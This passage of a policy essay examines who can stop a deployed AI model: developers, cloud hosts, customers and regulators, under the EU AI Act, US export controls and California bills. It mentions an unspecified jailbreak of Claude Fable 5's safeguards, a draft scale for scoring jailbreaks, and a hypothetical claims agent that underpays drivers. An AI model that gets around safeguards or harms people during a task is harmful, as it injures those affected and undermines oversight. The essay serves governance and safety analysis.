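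The researchers tested 24 model endpoints at three popular services. They sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared its answers with the typical answers, or "fingerprint", of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed the test, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API but about 37% through the three services.

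Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fingerprint is evidence of a swap but can't prove one. Their results don't cover the other 14 services, and they tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but not Claude. Still, a gap of 47 percentage points on the same questions is hard to explain as ordinary variation.

Mislabelling makes a stop hard to verify from outside. After a developer withdraws a model, a reseller could keep selling a different model under the old name, and its customers would think the withdrawn model was still running. More dangerously, a customer might ignore a warning about the faulty model answering its requests because the reseller has labelled it as a different one. If the insurer's software firm had bought access through such a reseller, the insurer could read the withdrawal notice for its model and still not know whether the notice applied to its claims.

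## Who should hold the power to stop, and what does the law require?

Contracts let many of the companies in the chain stop a model but almost never require a developer or host to do so. The law can require it, but so far lawmakers have mostly placed that duty on developers and firms that build products with AI, and have rarely mentioned hosts.

### The US order of June 2026

The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig for companies that use AI.

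Export controls mainly govern what leaves the country, but they also apply inside it through "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer in the same office, the law treats this as an export to India. This is how the order could cover foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

Neither Greenberg Traurig nor Anthropic, in its account of the episode, names the legal provision the department used. The department may have used its power under the Export Administration Regulations to tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular item. Such a letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation, which would be consistent with an order that took effect on a Friday evening. The department used letters of this kind in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China.

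It is also unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, since Fable's customers receive text and never the weights. In 2009 guidance, the department treated renting out computing power as a service that the regulations didn't cover. Anthropic obeyed the order, and the government lifted it 18 days later without settling the question.

The department isn't known to have sent a separate order to AWS, Google or Microsoft. AWS told its customers that it was acting on Anthropic's request. But if the order came under the Export Administration Regulations, the hosts couldn't safely have ignored it, because those regulations forbid anyone to supply an item knowing that the sale is part of a violation. Once AWS knew about the order, it would have risked breaking that rule by selling Fable 5 to foreigners.

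A customer could also make a deemed export itself if its foreign employees used Fable 5 through an internal tool. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that could call the model, including through fallbacks, and to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to it through a secondary platform. It also suggested recording when access ended and which model replaced it. The insurer in the claims example might struggle with the first step because it may not know where its agent's requests go.

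### The European Commission's power over models

The European Commission can also ask for a model to be stopped, and it too has to go through the developer. The EU's AI Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For Claude, that is Anthropic. Under the current text of *Article 93*, published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request safety measures if an evaluation has raised serious concern about an EU-wide risk.

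The Commission's AI Office can open a dialogue with the developer before requesting anything. If the developer of one of the riskiest models offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action.

A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Fable 5 had gone offline seven weeks before enforcement began.

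Article 93 doesn't mention hosts. If the Commission wanted Claude off Bedrock in Europe, it would ask Anthropic, which would then have to ask AWS, as Anthropic did in June. Anthropic could then face a fine over a copy of the model that only AWS can switch off. Every developer therefore has a good reason to insist on a right of recall in its contracts with hosts.

The EU procedure also gives developers some protection against a wrongful stop. The Act's introductory text, in a copy published by Springlex (2024), gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in an older EU law on product safety. Under that law, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, though the authority can skip the wait in urgent cases. Anthropic had no comparable period in June, when it cut off its customers within hours of receiving the order.

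### Duties on finished AI products

The Act's other duties to stop apply to AI systems, which are finished products, and mainly to those it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance, as well as safety components in machines and other regulated products.

The provider of such a product is the firm that puts it on the market, such as the software firm that built the claims agent. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

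A distributor that discovers such a fault must correct, withdraw or recall the system, or make sure that another responsible company does. If the system presents a risk, the distributor must also immediately inform the authorities and the provider or importer, according to the copy of *Article 24* published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Under Article 26, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system is dangerous even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Article 14 makes suspension easier by requiring the provider to design the system so that a person can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The safe state matters for an agent because a sudden loss of the model could leave a payment half recorded.

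None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), citing delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements that had made compliance harder than expected. The duties on distributors now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 24*. Providers' and deployers' duties start on the same dates.

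Even then, they probably wouldn't cover the insurer's agent. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not motor claims. The insurer could keep using an agent that underpays drivers without breaching the duty to suspend, though it might breach insurance law.

National authorities have a separate power over AI systems that endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If such a system also breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the company responsible to withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, according to the text published by Springlex. It can give this order to a provider, a distributor or a deployer, a wider choice of companies than the Commission has under Article 93.

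### Where does a host fit?

The AI Act has no category for a cloud company that runs another company's model. AWS isn't Claude's provider, because Anthropic developed the model and sells it under its own name. AWS doesn't look like a deployer either, since it runs Claude for other organisations' purposes.

"Distributor" comes closer. The Act defines a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available in the EU. But Bedrock customers usually buy access to a model, and under the Act a model is a component that becomes a system only when something more is added, such as a user interface. On that reading, AWS isn't a distributor when it offers Claude through an API, though it could become one by selling another firm's finished hiring tool.

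A regulator could argue that Bedrock's filters and tools turn a model into a system. The argument would be stronger for a ready-made agent than for plain API access. If the argument failed, the company that can switch off the model in minutes would have no duty under the Act to do so. The software firm would have to recall its product, even though it has no control over the model.

### California's attempt to bind both layers

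California came close to requiring both developers and cloud companies to have an off switch when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training and of any copies of the model it controlled. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

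Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability. If a customer rented enough computing power to train one of these models, the operator would have had to be able to shut down the machines that customer used to train or run its models.

Even so, the bill might not have covered Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic's duty applied only to copies under its control, and AWS controls the one on Bedrock. AWS's duty concerned customers renting computing power on a huge scale, and an insurer sending a few hundred claims a day is not that kind of customer. The bill seems to have been written for a developer renting machines, which is closer to the services Anthropic operates itself on AWS or Google Cloud.

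Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require a shutdown capability.

| Rule | Who has to act | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
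|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Suspend access for foreign nationals | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model if the Commission requests it | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
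| AI Act, Article 24 | Distributor of a high-risk system | Correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure another company does | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Suspend use and report the risk | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SB 1047 | Developers and operators of large clusters | Have the ability to shut down | Vetoed in 2024 |

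### Planning the stop in advance

A duty to stop a model is of little use if nobody has worked out how to do it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) takes the plans companies use to respond to computer break-ins and adapts them for AI models already in use. It lists five kinds of correction a developer can make: restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing features, forbidding some uses, and shutting the model down. Shutdown includes taking the model off the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, and keeping it offline until an independent review approves its return.

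They want developers to decide in advance what would trigger each step and who has the authority to take it, and to agree on fallbacks with customers, especially where lives depend on the service. In one of their invented cases, a company raises the number of prompts a user can send per hour, and people build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

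Such exceptions won't always be safe. In another of their cases, attackers use a leaked model to defeat a second company's filters. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but cuts everyone off because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue from there.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require any partner holding a copy of the weights to comply with decisions to restrict or stop the model. Of their recommendations, this one matters most for Bedrock. Anthropic's contract with AWS is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes this requirement.

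They also propose tools for cloud companies, including identity checks on large customers, a direct line to law enforcement, and ways to trace an incident to the customer behind it and to shut down a model. Developers, cloud companies and regulators would write a shared playbook setting out each party's responsibilities and when it must alert the others. Such a playbook might have made the June withdrawal easier, because Anthropic and the hosts would have known beforehand who had to act and in what order.

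### Clouds as regulators' helpers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly for giving cloud companies a role in enforcement. Governments already rely on airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and on banks to hold suspicious payments. A cloud company could similarly cut off a customer that breaks AI rules, or slow its work while someone investigates.

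They consider it highly feasible for a cloud company to suspend an account, since it controls the machines and already does this. They are much less confident that it could stop a particular model. A company that rents out computers can see how hard the chips are working, but it can't tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data.

This problem mostly does not arise on Bedrock, where every request names the model and AWS holds the weights. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they note that their ideas could still help governments regulate such services. Their doubt does apply to an open-weight model that a customer downloads and runs on rented machines. It may also apply when a developer runs its own service on a cloud's hardware. The cloud could cut off everything the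 developer runs there, but might be unable to pick out one faulty model.

### Do the procedures already exist?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use. One is a documented procedure for slowing a customer's access, suspending the customer, retiring a model on an announced timetable and, in a catastrophe, shutting down the whole platform. The paper gives this procedure the highest of its four readiness ratings, "currently deployable", based on evidence from AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

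That evidence is weaker than the rating suggests. Anthropic's usage policy describes escalating from throttling to suspension to termination, and Google has a procedure for revoking access to its most advanced models. But for AWS and OpenAI, Ansari relies on ordinary retirement notices, which give customers months to move. Ansari cites no vendor document about shutting down a platform in a catastrophe, and acknowledges that all four companies have only part of the procedure. The rating measures whether the basic technology is in commercial use, so a company can earn it without having practised an emergency stop.

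Ansari uses "deployer" to mean whoever serves the model, which is broader than its meaning in EU law. Ansari also rates how well each method works against an opponent. When a hostile government runs the model on its own machines, Ansari rates the stopping procedure and 16 of the other 19 methods inadequate, and none fully adequate. A company can suspend an account only on a platform it controls, and a government running the model itself doesn't need that platform.

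The US military isn't Anthropic's enemy in this sense, but its classified copy of Claude puts Anthropic in much the same technical position.

### Agreeing on how serious a flaw is

A playbook still needs some way to decide whether a flaw justifies a stop. In June, Amazon and Anthropic looked at the same way around Fable's safeguards and apparently drew different conclusions. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. As Anthropic described it when the controls were lifted, the draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

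- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on the first criterion, because Anthropic later found that several weaker models could do the same things, and low on the second, because the technique exposed only one narrow kind of behaviour. But someone had to test the weaker models to learn what they could do, and the government acted on the evening of 12 June without waiting for the results.

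For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple banks or power grids, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. It doesn't specify whether these include withdrawing the model, or who decides the severity score if a host disagrees with the developer. The scale also covers only jailbreaks, so the companies would need another way to judge failures that involve no attacker, such as a model misreading honest drivers' repair estimates.

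### The developer knows the model

Anthropic can test a suspected flaw in Claude, compare it with older versions and train a correction. It is also the only company that deals with every host, so it can ask all of them to stop serving the model at the same time. If AWS acts alone, an attacker can move to Google Cloud. These are good reasons to make the developer responsible for faults in the model itself, as the Commission's power under Article 93 effectively does.

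But the developer also has the most to lose from admitting that its model is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and that this risk becomes harder to accept as more products depend on the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, when few businesses had built anything on either. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days. Nobody has withdrawn a leading model that thousands of companies had relied on for a year.

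A developer may also stop serving a customer for the wrong reasons. Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that a competitor would buy Windsurf. If developers could have an account closed on every platform by declaring an emergency, some might use that power against competitors. Hosts would therefore need at least a short written reason from the developer before closing an account.

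O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers could cover part of one another's losses when one of them has to withdraw a model for safety reasons, much as shipowners share large losses through mutual insurance clubs. This would make it less costly for a developer to act cautiously. The club would need strict membership rules, or careless developers would collect money that careful ones had paid in.

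### The host controls the machines

A host can stop a model on its own service without anyone else's agreement, even if the developer is slow to act, bankrupt or hacked. It can also check for misuse independently. Google, for example, runs its own check for child abuse images on pictures that customers send to Claude, in addition to Anthropic's filters. Ansari points out that the developer can't disable this second check.

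The drawback is that hosts know less about the models and have conflicts of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell models that compete with those they host, and Amazon also owns part of Anthropic. A host might stop a competitor's model too readily, or leave a model running too long to protect an investment. In June, Amazon took its concerns about Fable 5 to officials and kept selling the model. That may have been sensible, but it shows that a host won't necessarily stop a model even when it has the evidence and the power to do so.

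A legal duty to stop would instead encourage hosts to suspend customers too readily. Hosts' contracts already protect them from most claims by customers they cut off. If they could also be fined for acting too late, their safest choice would be to suspend at the first complaint, and businesses that had done nothing wrong would lose service. Heim and colleagues raise a related privacy concern, because a host that has to judge what its customers are doing needs to see more of their data.

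### The customer knows the consequences

The insurer knows which payments are pending, which drivers are waiting for money, and whether its staff can take over by hand. Neither AWS nor Anthropic can see any of this. A customer can also stop one agent without disturbing anyone else, so a mistaken stop does little harm. The EU's future duties on deployers and its requirement for a stop button are based on the same reasoning.

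This matters most where stopping a model could hurt people. If a hospital uses a model to sort emergency calls, suddenly withdrawing it might be more dangerous than leaving a known flaw that staff can watch for. O'Brien and colleagues accept that shutting down a model could cost lives in some industries, so they emphasize fallbacks. The customer has to build and test those fallbacks, because the developer can't handle a hospital's calls for it.

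Customers are poor judges, however, when the harm falls on someone else. A fraudster won't switch off the model that writes the scam messages, and an insurer may be slow to investigate an agent that saves it money by underpaying drivers. Even after deciding to stop, a customer can take a long time to do it. The Pentagon gave its offices months to remove Anthropic's products.

### Several independent switches

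Because each party has a different weakness, letting any of them stop the model makes it less likely that a dangerous model keeps running, though it also has drawbacks. Suppose each of three companies has a 30% chance of failing to stop one. If their failures are independent, all three fail in only 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

But suppose each company also has a 5% chance in any year of stopping a harmless model by mistake. The chance that at least one of the three makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Giving more companies the power to stop a model makes wrongful stops more likely, and a stop that covers all users harms every business that depends on the model.

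The benefit can also disappear if each company pays less attention because it expects the others to act. If each one's chance of failure rises to 70% as a result, all three fail in 34% of cases, slightly more often than one attentive company would alone. Their failures are also unlikely to be independent, since a host and a customer may both be waiting for the developer's opinion.

The day before the Fable order could be an example of this. Anthropic, AWS and the government all knew about the jailbreak, and each looked to somebody else to act. It could equally have been justified restraint, because later tests suggested that the flaw was minor. We can't tell which it was from one case, but a written rule about who had to decide would at least have made someone responsible for the choice.

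The arguments point toward several powers to stop a model, each with a different scope and a named party responsible for it. A customer should always be able to stop its own agent without giving a reason. The developer should have to decide whether a fault in the model warrants a stop and tell every host, and hosts should have to carry out that decision by a set deadline. AWS could then act without first judging whether Anthropic was right, and Anthropic would be responsible if the decision was wrong.

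A host would also need some power to stop a model itself, in case the developer ignores a real danger. It could place a short hold on the model, perhaps for a day or two, while someone independent examined the evidence, much as a bank delays a suspicious payment. The time limit would reduce the damage from a mistaken hold, and a host that repeatedly used holds against a competitor's model would soon have to justify them.

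Governments can resolve a deadlock between companies, and they can order all the hosts to stop a model at the same time. But officials have conflicts of interest too. In June 2026, the government that ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 was also fighting the company in court over its military contracts. An emergency order should therefore include written reasons and be open to quick review by a judge. Anthropic said in June that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig.

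Whoever orders a stop, someone else should probably approve the restart. The developer and the host both lose money every day the model is offline, and customers will press them to restore it. For Fable 5, government researchers tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Ansari suggests borrowing from aviation, where crash investigators work for neither the airline nor its regulator, and staff can report a fault without supplying evidence against themselves. A similar body for AI could check a developer's repair before hosts restored the model, and could tell the public when a stop had been a mistake.
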